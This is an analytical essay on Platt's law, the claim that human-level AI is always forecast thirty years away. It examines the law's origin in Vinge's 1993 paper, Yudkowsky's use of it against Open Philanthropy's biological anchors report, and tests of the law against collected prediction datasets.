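# Platt's law: why forecasts of human-level AI kept landing thirty years ahead

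## What is Platt's law and where does it come from?

Platt's law is a half-serious rule that predictions of human-level artificial intelligence place it about thirty years ahead, no matter who makes them or when. It is named after the writer Charles Platt and became known through Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), a long essay in dialogue form.

Yudkowsky has written about the prospect of superhuman AI since the 1990s. In the essay, he argues with imagined versions of people who tried to predict when it would arrive. The last is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety and produced a long report on the question in 2020. Before discussing the reasoning, he asks whether the report expects human-level AI in about thirty years. The imagined foundation replies that its median estimate is 2050, with wide margins on either side. He answers with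 a law "generalized by Charles Platt", under which "any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years out". The law takes up only a few lines of a very long dialogue, and he bases his main case against the report on other arguments.

"Strong AI" is an older name for what most people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Forecasters define it differently. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, for instance, defines it as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Open Philanthropy's report instead forecast transformative AI, which Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* defines as AI that would, if widely deployed, bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. These events could happen in different years, so two people who agree on every technical question can still give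 different dates, and anyone who pools their forecasts will mistake the gap for a disagreement.

Two more terms make the law precise enough to test. A forecaster's median date is the year by which they give a 50% chance that the event will have happened. The forecast distance is the number of years from when the forecast was made to its median date, or to the date it names if it has no median. Someone who in 2020 gave even odds of AGI by 2050 had a median date of 2050 and a forecast distance of thirty years. Many older predictions give only a single year or a deadline. Yudkowsky remarks that in 1999 almost nobody was putting probability distributions on such things.

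### Platt's remark

Platt's law goes back to a sentence in brackets in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, presented the paper in March 1993 at a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, run by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and the old models of the future stop working. He expected such intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades. He added that Platt had pointed out that "AI enthusiasts have been making claims like this for the last thirty years".

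Vinge's bibliography gives the source of this remark as "Private Communication". The same entry appears in the symposium's proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), so a later reprint did not drop a printed source. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version of the essay, repeats the remark and names Platt without a note.

General searches turn up no statement of the law by Platt himself, though one of his articles may contain it. Yudkowsky cites only Vinge. He dates Platt's generalisation to the 1980s but gives no source for the date, and Vinge does not say when Platt made the remark. All that is firmly known about the law's origin therefore comes from Vinge's paraphrase of something Platt told him in private.

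### From a complaint to a law

Vinge's sentence and Yudkowsky's law both contain the words "thirty years", but Vinge was describing how long enthusiasts had been making their predictions, roughly since 1963. Yudkowsky's law is about how far in the future they expect human-level AI to arrive.

The two meanings partly overlap. Vinge reports that Platt was complaining about "claims like this", and Vinge had just claimed that superhuman intelligence would come within the next thirty years. If "like this" means "with the same number in it", Platt was complaining that people had said "thirty years" for thirty years, which is close to the law. If it means only "that the event is near", he was complaining about a habit of optimism and had no particular number in mind. Vinge's paraphrase fits either reading. The same essay includes a forecast of the kind Platt may have had in mind. The mathematician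 I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more probably than not come within the twentieth century. His median date was therefore no later than 2000, which was at most 35 years ahead and possibly only twenty.

Even on the generous reading, the law does not follow from the complaint. Suppose that enthusiasts in 1963 had promised human-level AI in ten years, and that others had made the same promise in 1973 and 1983. Platt could have complained in the same words Vinge reports, even though every forecast was ten years ahead. The complaint would also fit if everyone from 1963 to 1993 had named the year 2000, although the forecast distance would have shrunk from 37 years to seven.

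The change of wording also broadened the law. Platt was talking about enthusiasts, who would be expected to err on the early side, while Yudkowsky's law covers any forecaster, including sober institutions. It also extends Platt's observation about past forecasts to future ones. Yudkowsky also adds a cause, writing that thirty years is the time that ends up sounding "reasonable" to would-be forecasters. Nothing in Vinge's sentence supports this psychological claim. It may still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from the forecasts themselves.

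### Vinge's two forecasts

Vinge tried to guard against this complaint in his own forecast. Directly after mentioning Platt, he wrote that he would be more specific to avoid "a relative-time ambiguity": "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." A forecast that names calendar years can be checked once they pass, whereas a person can repeat "within thirty years" for a lifetime without being proved wrong.

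His essay therefore contains two forecasts. The abstract opens with the prediction that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", which sets a deadline of 2023. The body gives a range of 2005 to 2030, which is 12 to 37 years from the date of writing, with a midpoint a little under 25 years out. Both forecasts concern intelligence above the human level, and Vinge allowed for several routes to it besides AI, including computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvement of the human mind. The 2023 deadline has passed, but the range has about four years left.

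Yudkowsky guesses that the headline was a knowing joke, though he says one would have to ask Vinge. Vinge cites Platt later in the same essay, so he may have chosen thirty years to make fun of himself. On this reading, he was telling an audience that had heard the older forecasts to stop predicting strong AI in thirty years and start predicting superintelligence in thirty years, which matters far more. Yudkowsky also thinks the range should be treated as Vinge's real prediction instead of the headline.

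The guess is plausible, since Vinge clearly knew how his number would sound, but he may not have been joking. In the essay, he describes an August 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. That means between 2002 and 2032, almost exactly Vinge's range. Vinge gave the hardware trend as the main reason for his prediction, so if he accepted that forecast, he could have written "within thirty years" as a round summary of it.

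Whether Vinge counts as a case of Platt's law depends on which of his forecasts we use. His headline forecast fits the law exactly, but the range he asked readers to hold him to comes out several years short of thirty.

### Four versions of the law

People sometimes mean different things by Platt's law, and evidence against one meaning may not count against another. Let *t* be the year someone makes a forecast and *D* the year they predict, so *D* − *t* is the forecast distance.

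| Version | Content | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | *D* = *t* + 30 for every forecast | One forecast at a clearly different distance |
| Average | Distances vary, but the typical *D* − *t* is about 30 | A fair sample whose typical distance is, say, 15 or 50 |
| Moving-date | The typical *D*, plotted against *t*, has slope 1 | Typical dates that stay put, move earlier, or slip much more slowly than the calendar |
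| Loose | *D* − *t* is usually "a few decades" | Typical distances of a few years, or of a century |

Yudkowsky's strict version is false, so only the other three are worth testing. He can hardly mean it literally, since his own dialogue quotes a forecast he made in 1999, as a teenager, that AI would improve itself past the human level in 2020, 21 years later. In the proceedings of the symposium where Vinge spoke, the notes on a workshop that Moravec led predict that machines will become more intelligent than their makers between 2030 and 2050, which was 37 to 57 years off. 80,000 Hours quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in June 2026 that AGI was only "a few years out".

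The average version and the moving-date version sound alike, but either can be true without the other. Suppose forecasters spread evenly over the years from 1960 to 2000 all predict 2010. The distance to the predicted date shrinks from fifty years to ten, and its mean and median are both exactly thirty, so the average version holds even though the date never moves. Now suppose forecasters always say "fifteen years". The predicted date recedes by one year per year, as the moving-date version requires, but the average distance is fifteen years, so the average version fails.

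If predicted dates follow a straight line, *D* = *a* + *bt*, where *t* is the year of the forecast, then the distance to the predicted date is *D* − *t* = *a* + (*b* − 1)*t*. This distance stays constant only when the slope, *b*, is 1. When *b* = 0, the predicted date is fixed and the distance falls by a year each year. When *b* = ½, the predicted date moves six months later each year, so the distance falls by only six months. When *b* is above 1, the distance grows. The slope therefore shows how the distance changes over time, which an average distance cannot show. It does not show that anybody changed their mind, because the slope can be 1 either when the same people keep postponing their predicted dates or when each new generation starts from the same distance as the last.

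The moving-date version of the law is the one that makes it a criticism. People laugh at a technology that is always thirty years away because the predicted date keeps receding, and they would laugh just the same if the figure were fifteen. Vinge named calendar years to keep his own forecast from moving in this way.

The loose version, that forecasts tend to fall a few decades ahead, is the hardest to refute and therefore the least useful. In 2020, any date from about 2040 to 2070 would have satisfied it. The same pattern holds for many large projects that people think are possible but do not yet know how to carry out. To cast doubt on a particular forecast, a critic would have to show either that forecasts cluster around thirty years for no clear reason or that the predicted date moves back as fast as time passes.

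### The report that Yudkowsky had in view

The forecast that brought the law into circulation is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, generally known as the biological anchors report. As Scott Alexander (2022) summarises it in *Biological Anchors*, the report compares two quantities over time. The first is the computation needed to train a transformative AI. Cotra estimates this from biological reference points, or "anchors", chiefly the amount of computation a human brain performs, and lets the requirement fall each year as researchers find more efficient algorithms. The second is the computation somebody could afford for a single training run, which rises as chips get cheaper, the economy grows and investors put more money into AI. The forecast is the year in which the two quantities meet. Because estimates of the requirement differ enormously, Cotra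 weights several of them, which gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky's dialogue gives the predicted year as 2050 and Alexander gives it as 2052, so the forecast was either thirty or thirty-two years ahead. Either figure fits both the average version of the law and the loose one. A single forecast is not evidence for or against the moving-date version, because it can't show whether the predicted date moves over time.

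## How was the law used against the biological anchors report?

Yudkowsky used Platt's law to suggest that the report's date came from what forecasters find believable rather than from its calculations. He wrote both sides of the fictional dialogue, so the imagined foundation's concessions are evidence only of what he thought it should concede.

Before Yudkowsky brings up the law, he goes through several earlier attempts to predict from biology when strong AI would arrive. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec therefore expected strong AI around that year. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's main argument against the report, which he also makes against Moravec and his successors, is that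 an AI will use computation so differently from a brain that comparing the two cannot yield a date. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect AGI in the year when a computer could first draw 20 watts.

### The argument in steps

The argument from Platt's law is separate. Yudkowsky never sets it out in one place, but his remarks add up to this:

1. The report's model contains quantities that the evidence does not settle, so its author had to choose values for them.
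2. Thirty years is the distance that sounds reasonable to people who forecast strong AI.
3. The report's median falls about thirty years after the report.
4. A sense of what sounds reasonable may therefore have steered the choices, in which case the date reflects the psychology of forecasters and not the world.

Yudkowsky makes the claim about unsettled quantities as a joke. The imagined foundation expects better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. He answers that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" let the model hit thirty years so exactly. A parameter is underdetermined when the evidence allows many values for it. Over thirty years, the computation needed falls about a thousandfold if it halves every three years and about 33,000-fold if it halves every two. Two halving times that both look defensible in 2020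 therefore give requirements for 2050 that differ by a factor of 32.

The foundation also points to the report's wide margins of error and its several methods of estimation. Yudkowsky replies that doing the wrong thing in several ways does not make it right. Wide margins are no defence against this charge either, because a bias can shift the middle of a distribution however wide it is.

A result near thirty years is grounds for suspicion only if real forecasters favour that number. Suppose, for illustration, that authors guided by what sounds reasonable give an answer within five years of thirty half the time, and that authors with a sound method do so one time in eight. A result near thirty then multiplies the odds of the psychological explanation by four. If the first group's answers are just as scattered as the second's, the result doesn't change the odds.

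Some evidence from people close to the report's author points the other way. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, reopened the dispute by asking for evidence that he had judged the foundation unfairly. In the discussion that followed, the philosopher Toby Ord described a 2017 exercise in which he and staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, plotted their probabilities for AGI over time without seeing each other's answers. The eight median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034, 17 years ahead. None was thirty years ahead, and the nearest to that was 2054, at 37 years. Eight people are a small sample, but they worked on the same questions as Cotra.

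Even if every step holds, the argument only removes a reason to trust 2050. A date picked because it sounds reasonable carries no information about AI, so a reader who moved towards 2050 because of the report should go back to their earlier view. They have no new reason to favour 2030 or 2100. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in the dialogue. When the foundation complains that he is calling its estimate both uninformative and too late, he grants that the complaint is partly fair. He replies that the method reveals very little about when AGI will arrive, and that he thinks the report's dates are too late because of his own view of AI. Four years later, in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong, he summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know". He explained that he had added that her dates were too late in case anyone insisted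 on knowing the direction of the error.

### The coincidence reply

Yudkowsky gives the imagined foundation a good answer to the law. The foundation says that a completely valid method might give 2050 no matter what year someone used it, and that it might just have happened to write the method up first in 2020. It adds that the report tries to show this by arguing that the same method would also have given about 2050 if used in earlier years.

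Such a method would have put AGI sixty years ahead in 1990 and would put it ten years ahead in 2040. Its forecast would be exactly thirty years ahead only once, but anyone who used it between 2015 and 2025 would have got a figure within five years of Platt's, so the coincidence is not a large one. It would also be a counterexample to the moving-date version of the law.

Yudkowsky's character does not engage with this. He says that people keep trying biology-inspired estimates and that they have never worked. He predicts that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another one that puts AGI thirty years away. He has shifted from how one method behaves over time to the record of a whole family of methods. Early evidence also goes against his prediction. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander describes Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the report, which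 had a median of 2043, only twenty years ahead.

Yudkowsky comes closer to an answer later, when the foundation claims that its model fits the past well. He objects that anyone looking back can find some trend that AI followed, but he does not remember people picking out the right trend beforehand. This is a fair objection to the claim that the method, if used in 1990, would have forecast 2050. Nobody ran it then, and a modeller who reconstructs the forecast in 2020 already knows how the hardware and algorithms turned out.

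The dialogue also suggests that the predicted date could keep moving back without anyone changing a method's parameters, if each new method replaces an old one whose date has passed or come too close. Moravec compared AI with the computation needed to run a brain, while Cotra put most of her weight on the much larger amount needed to train an artificial one. The imagined foundation sees this change as correcting a mistake, and Yudkowsky answers that the previous forecaster thought the same about his own correction.

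### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, replied to Yudkowsky within weeks. Most of his reply defended the report as a way to put rough bounds on the date of transformative AI. He also argued that Yudkowsky exaggerated how precise Platt's law was and how well the report fit it. He doubted that a trend line through recorded forecasts would lie close to thirty years, and a regression by the researcher Matthew Barnett partly supported him. Karnofsky's own median was forty years away, around 2060, while several people he knew had interpreted the same report and arrived at medians of fifteen years or less.

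These differences show that the report did not automatically lead readers to a thirty-year forecast. But they also support Yudkowsky's claim that the evidence does not settle the model's parameters, since informed people drew dates at least 25 years apart from the same analysis. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, recalled in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each parameter to the value he thought more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the method could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, he did not admit that he had started with the intuition and chosen the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

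Karnofsky thought it would have been more reasonable to make the softer accusation that the report fell in the same "a few decades" range as AI forecasts had for a long time. He did not think this counted for much against the report either, because "a few decades" had been a good forecast over the previous few decades if transformative AI arrived when he expected, and even more so if it arrived when Yudkowsky expected.

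His main example was Moravec, whom he credited with a forecast of 2010 to 2020. He thought this impressive for 1988, when nobody knew how to build human-level AI and most people assumed it was far off. Moravec may deserve even more credit. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with the report, read Moravec as expecting AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030. Another commenter quoted a page of *Mind Children* where Moravec puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028.

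Whether "a few decades" was a good forecast depends on when AGI arrives. The table shows how far off a forecast of exactly thirty years would be for three possible arrival dates.

| Year of forecast | Predicted date | If AGI arrives in 2030 | If in 2045 | If in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2000 | 30 years too early | 45 too early | 60 too early |
| 1990 | 2020 | 10 too early | 25 too early | 40 too early |
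| 2000 | 2030 | exact | 15 too early | 30 too early |
| 2010 | 2040 | 10 too late | 5 too early | 20 too early |
| 2020 | 2050 | 20 too late | 5 too late | 10 too early |

A range allows more error than a single number, but not much more. If "a few decades" means twenty to forty years, the forecast is correct only when made between forty and twenty years before AGI. If AGI arrives in 2030, the forecast was correct from 1990 to 2010. If AGI arrives in 2060, Karnofsky's own median for transformative AI, the forecast is correct from 2020 to 2040, and everybody who said "a few decades" before 2020 expected AGI too early.

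By this standard, Karnofsky's defence of the older forecasts fails if human-level AI arrives on his own date, and works much better if it arrives on Yudkowsky's, around 2030. But arrival around 2030 would also make the 2020 report's forecast twenty years too late, since no single date can make "a few decades" correct in both 1990 and 2020.

Karnofsky was using a looser standard, though, because he was comparing Moravec with people who dismissed the whole subject. A forecast that puts the date thirty years too early may still be more useful than no forecast. This is a reasonable way to decide whether a method deserves attention, but it does not help much in choosing between 2035 and 2050, which was closer to what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

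Recent opinion has moved towards the earlier dates. Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible and that most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Barnett disagrees, at least about the event Cotra was forecasting. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2025 post, he pointed out that Cotra's definition requires AI capable of making the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. He still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for that event, and his own was around 2045, which would make the report only a few years too late.

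Karnofsky is therefore right that the report's resemblance to earlier forecasts does not refute it. His stronger claim, that those forecasts were good, cannot be tested until AGI arrives.

### Does the essay need the law?

Readers disagreed about how much of Yudkowsky's case rests on Platt's law. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo called the truth of the law "a big crux", meaning that the wider disagreement depended on it. He read Yudkowsky as saying that the model had enough free parameters to produce a wide range of dates, and that hidden biases had led to one about thirty years ahead. He argued that there would be less reason to suspect those biases if forecasts typically fell ten or sixty years ahead.

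Adam Shimi, another commenter, thought the law was probably the least important topic in the essay. If nobody in history had ever predicted AGI in thirty years, he wrote, Yudkowsky's arguments would be just as strong. He gave several pieces of evidence from the text:

- After the joke about tunable parameters, the imagined foundation merely says "Eliezer", as one might to a friend who has gone too far. Shimi took this as a sign that Yudkowsky knew the remark was a quip.
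- Platt's name appears only six times in about 20,000 words.
- The character who spends the most time defending a thirty-year median is Humbali, a deliberately foolish advocate of humility, and not the foundation.
- The essay makes sense without the law, as an argument that biology cannot show how much computation AGI will need.
- Yudkowsky insists throughout on understanding underlying causes, so it would be odd for him to rely on a superficial match between two numbers.

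Shimi is right about the main argument, because the objection that an AI and a brain use computation in different ways would be equally strong if the report had said 2035 or 2090. Earlier in the dialogue, Yudkowsky also says that the failure of previous arguments may justify "defeasible skepticism, but not invincible skepticism" towards a new one. Platt's law is a record of such failures, so by his own rule it cannot settle the matter.

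But Shimi goes too far in calling the law superfluous. The foundation says "Eliezer" in the same tone at one other point, just after Yudkowsky has said that its dates are too late. He plainly meant that, and he repeated it in 2025, so the rebuke does not show that he was joking. He next turns to Platt's law and says that part of his "actual sense of indignation" comes from seeing thirty years still sound reasonable in 2020, when he thought the signs of approaching AI were already plain. The law also offers an explanation of why the report came out at 2050 and not at 2035 or 2090, which the main argument, that biology gives no information about the date, cannot explain.

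The text therefore supports Shimi on whether the report's method is sound and Kokotajlo on why it produced the date it did. A reader who accepts the argument about brains and computation can reject the report without the law. If that argument seems weak, only a suspicion remains, and its strength depends on whether forecasts really cluster around thirty years.

### Too early or too late?

In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander noticed a tension in Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky invites readers to distrust the new report because its predecessors were wrong, and he argues that its forecast is too late. But Alexander points out that Moravec's error was to expect AI too soon. Someone who knew only that people since the 1960s had been predicting AGI in thirty years, and that it had not arrived by 2020, would naturally move the date later than 2050.

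The two claims are compatible. If forecasts always put AGI thirty years away, they are too early until thirty years before it arrives, and too late after that. Yudkowsky could therefore believe that such forecasts were too early in 1970 and too late in 2020. But to know which is true now, we need some idea of when AGI will arrive, and the law cannot give us one.

Yudkowsky separately argued for an earlier date because knowledge of how to build AI accumulates and researchers look for methods that need less computation. By 2050, he thought, they would probably have found a better route than the one the report assumed. The imagined foundation replies that the same argument, made in 1988, would have wrongly implied that AGI would come even before 2010. Yudkowsky gives this objection some weight, and elsewhere in the dialogue he says he moves his own estimates a little later because events tend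 to run slower than he expects. Alexander also considered it a strong reply that new methods can need more computation, as deep learning did compared with anything Moravec had in mind.

So far the direction of Yudkowsky's guess has held up better than his reason for it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judges the report's date about twenty years too late, even though no new approach has replaced deep learning. He finds the largest error in the report's estimate of how fast algorithms would improve, the parameter Yudkowsky had joked about.

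## Do recorded predictions fall thirty years ahead?

Yudkowsky's suspicion is plausible only if forecasters do favour thirty years. Six well-known predictions are a first check. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer could fool the average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy as much computation as a human brain performs. The table also includes Good's ultraintelligent machine, Cotra's report and Moravec's *Mind Children*, for which it uses Yudkowsky's date for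 now.

| Forecaster | Year made | Year named | Distance | What the forecast was about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | about 2000 | 50 | A computer that often passes for human in a short conversation |
| Simon | 1965 | 1985 | 20 | Machines able to do any work a man can do |
| Good | 1965 | 2000 | 35 | A machine that far surpasses any person intellectually |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | 22 | Strong AI, on Yudkowsky's reading |
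| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2023 | 22 | Computing power equal to one human brain for $1,000 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2052 | 32 | Transformative AI |

The median distance is 27 years and the mean is almost exactly thirty, which seems to support the average version of the law. But the distances range from 20 to 50 years, and only Good's and Cotra's are within five years of thirty. To test the moving-date version, we can fit a least-squares line through all six predictions. Its slope is 0.8, so the predicted date moves later by a little under ten months each year. Leaving out Turing's prediction raises the slope to 1.03, almost exactly the one year per year that this version requires.

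These six predictions prove very little, because they were hand-picked and removing one changes the result. People remember most of them because the forecasters were famous, and Cotra's is included only because the argument about the law is about her report. The six also concern different events. Turing predicted a computer that could keep up a conversation for five minutes, while Good predicted one that could outdo everyone at everything.

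### What did Moravec predict?

The entry for Moravec depends on which passage of his book is used, since the book contains at least four possible distances. Yudkowsky's date of 2010 comes from a sentence about hardware, which Christiano quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. In it, Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to match the computing power of a brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. That sentence gives no date for human-level AI, but other parts of the book do. On page 68, as a commenter noted, Moravec puts human equivalence forty years away. In the opening line, which Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted, he says he believes that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years".

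| What Moravec expected in *Mind Children* | Year | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A $10 million supercomputer as powerful as a brain | before 2010 | up to 22 |
| "Human equivalence" | 2028 | 40 |
| A $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain | 2030 | 42 |
| Robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | 50 |

Yudkowsky replied to the critics that Moravec might have changed his argument between 1988 and 1998, after seeing ten more years pass. Early reviews count against this, because they show that the later dates were in the book from the start. Kirkus printed the fifty-year line in September 1988, and The New York Review of Books reported that Moravec expected practical robots to reach human equivalence in "a mere forty years".

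Moravec's own account supports the critics too. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his dates had always depended on how much money somebody would spend. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s no such programme was in sight, and he estimated about twenty years with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made. By the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely to him, so for *Mind Children* he worked out when the power would become cheap. He remembered the answer as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The price differs from the one in the passage Christiano quoted, but neither version puts strong AI in 2010.

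Moravec also gave separate dates for the hardware and the robots. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to be powerful enough in the 2020s. But in a 1995 interview with Charles Platt for *Wired*, which Elon University lists in its collection of old predictions, he said that robots as smart as people could exist by 2040, 45 years away.

The evidence is that Moravec did not expect AI to arrive as soon as the fastest supercomputer was powerful enough. Yudkowsky's reading depends on Moravec having expected that, so forty years is the better entry. This change raises the median of the six predictions from 27 years to 33½, from below Platt's figure to above it.

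### The collected predictions

A larger sample gives each such choice less weight. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), paid for a systematic search of the literature. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed those 95.

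Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, first reduced every prediction to a single year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the median answer. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions that covered only superintelligent AI or only AI below human level, because the list had few of either, in roughly equal numbers.

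Some phrases didn't fit these rules, so Armstrong had to judge whether "within thirty years" and "during this century" named a range or a deadline. This matters for testing Platt's law because "within thirty years" counts as thirty years ahead if it is a deadline, but only fifteen if it is a range. With Moravec at forty years, the median for the famous six is 33½ years if Simon and Good were giving deadlines and 27 if they were giving ranges. Kurzweil's entry is also open to dispute, because his 2023 was a date for hardware. Armstrong and Sotala quote him as saying that one of his "key (and consistent)" predictions was a computer that passes the Turing test by 2029, which would put him 28 years ahead in 2001 instead of 22.

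Armstrong and Sotala tested a piece of folklore similar to Platt's law, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, and found some support for it. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. That ten-year band therefore held 36% of all the predictions. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Predictions outside that band were widely scattered. Gaps of fifty years between forecasters were common, and seven dates were later than 2100. They called the expert cluster "weak evidence" that experts prefer that distance.

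Predictions can peak at about twenty years ahead and still have a median of thirty. A forecast cannot be less than zero years ahead but can be centuries ahead, so the distribution has a long upper tail, and the most common value in such a distribution is usually below the median. The peak does count against Yudkowsky's explanation of the law. If thirty years were the distance that sounds reasonable to forecasters, the most common prediction should be about thirty years.

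Armstrong's midpoint rule could have created part of the peak, since it turns "within forty years" into twenty. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from the research group AI Impacts, avoids this problem by recording the earliest year in which a person's statement implied that human-level AI would more likely than not exist. "Within forty years" then counts as forty. But this rule can record dates that are too late. If an interviewer asks someone who expects AI in 2020 whether it will exist in 2060, they will say yes, and the dataset will list 2060 as their forecast. The recorded years are therefore the latest that people could have meant, and some of the true median dates must be earlier.

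AI Impacts also cleaned the list, reducing it from 95 entries to 65. It removed summaries of surveys, duplicates, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and some that looked biased in ways nobody could correct. It kept only one prediction per person in any ten-year period, and added a few that the first search had missed. In the new list, the median predicted date was 2037, and the median time between a prediction and its predicted date was thirty years, the same as in Platt's law.

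### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion was that experts and non-experts make the same predictions. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet mistake, and both authors agreed with her. The public data recorded how each person had arrived at their date, but not whether the person was an expert. It labelled 62 predictions "expert authority". Treating that label as a sign of expertise could count an AI researcher who gave reasons for a forecast as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts as an expert.

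Grace also found that Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others each appeared at least twice, on both sides of the supposed divide. These repeats made up a little over a tenth of the data. They might affect the cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years, because a forecaster who keeps giving the same date is counted each time. The misread column does not affect the cluster, because 34 of the 95 predictions fall in that range however one divides them.

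Armstrong responded with a recount that used AI Impacts' rule and its four categories of forecaster. The first two columns of figures below are his, and the last gives AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
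| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still tended to choose 10 to 25 years, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The 54% for AGI researchers is seven people out of thirteen. Overall, 36% of predictions fall in this range, the same share as before, but the range is now fifteen years wide instead of ten, so the predictions are less concentrated than they first appeared.

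The groups differ by more than the law could explain. Among predictions made since 2000, the median prediction from other AI researchers is 18 years later than that of people who work specifically on AGI. If a list included more AGI researchers, its typical prediction would be fewer years ahead, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Thirty years is the median of a very wide spread of predictions, and few people seem to have picked a figure close to it. Half the predictions are thirty years ahead or less. Armstrong's band of 10 to 25 years contains 36% of all predictions, so at most about 14% can lie between 25 and 30. Another 22% are more than 75 years ahead, which leaves about 28% between 30 and 75. Unless many of those are at thirty or just above it, fewer than one prediction in five is within five years of Platt's number.

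This weakens the argument against Cotra. The earlier illustration assumed that forecasters who go by what sounds reasonable choose a date near thirty years ahead half the time, so such a date multiplied the odds of the psychological explanation by four. If they choose one only one time in five, as the recorded predictions suggest, the multiplier falls to 1.6.

### Barnett's thirty-year line

Matthew Barnett made the most direct test of the law in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He added a line for predictions exactly thirty years ahead to one of AI Impacts' graphs and judged the law "pretty much empirically validated", at least by the standards he would expect of a half-joking law. Karnofsky disagreed because he thought a proper trend line would differ considerably from Barnett's and would show predictions more than thirty years ahead by 2020.

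Barnett then fitted a line by ordinary least squares, and Karnofsky turned out to be right on both points. *Biological Anchors* reproduces the exchange, in which Barnett concedes that the trend line "doesn't look great for Platt's law". The line implies that a typical forecaster in 2020 would have named a later date than Cotra did.

But Barnett pointed out that least squares is very sensitive to outliers. It picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, so one huge error can outweigh hundreds of small ones. Armstrong admits in *AI timeline prediction data* that one such outlier in the original list is his own. In 2007 he predicted AI for 2207, a date he no longer stood by five years later. That prediction lies 170 years above the thirty-year line, so its squared error is 28,900, the same as the total for 289 predictions that each miss the line by ten years.

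The predictions in AI Impacts' cleaned list have a median date of 2037 but a mean of 2067. AI Impacts calls the mean "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates produce it. A least-squares line estimates something like a mean for each year, so extreme dates can distort it too.

Barnett therefore dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he said he chose "super arbitrarily", and ran the regression again. The new line looked much closer to Platt's, and the median prediction fell 25 years ahead.

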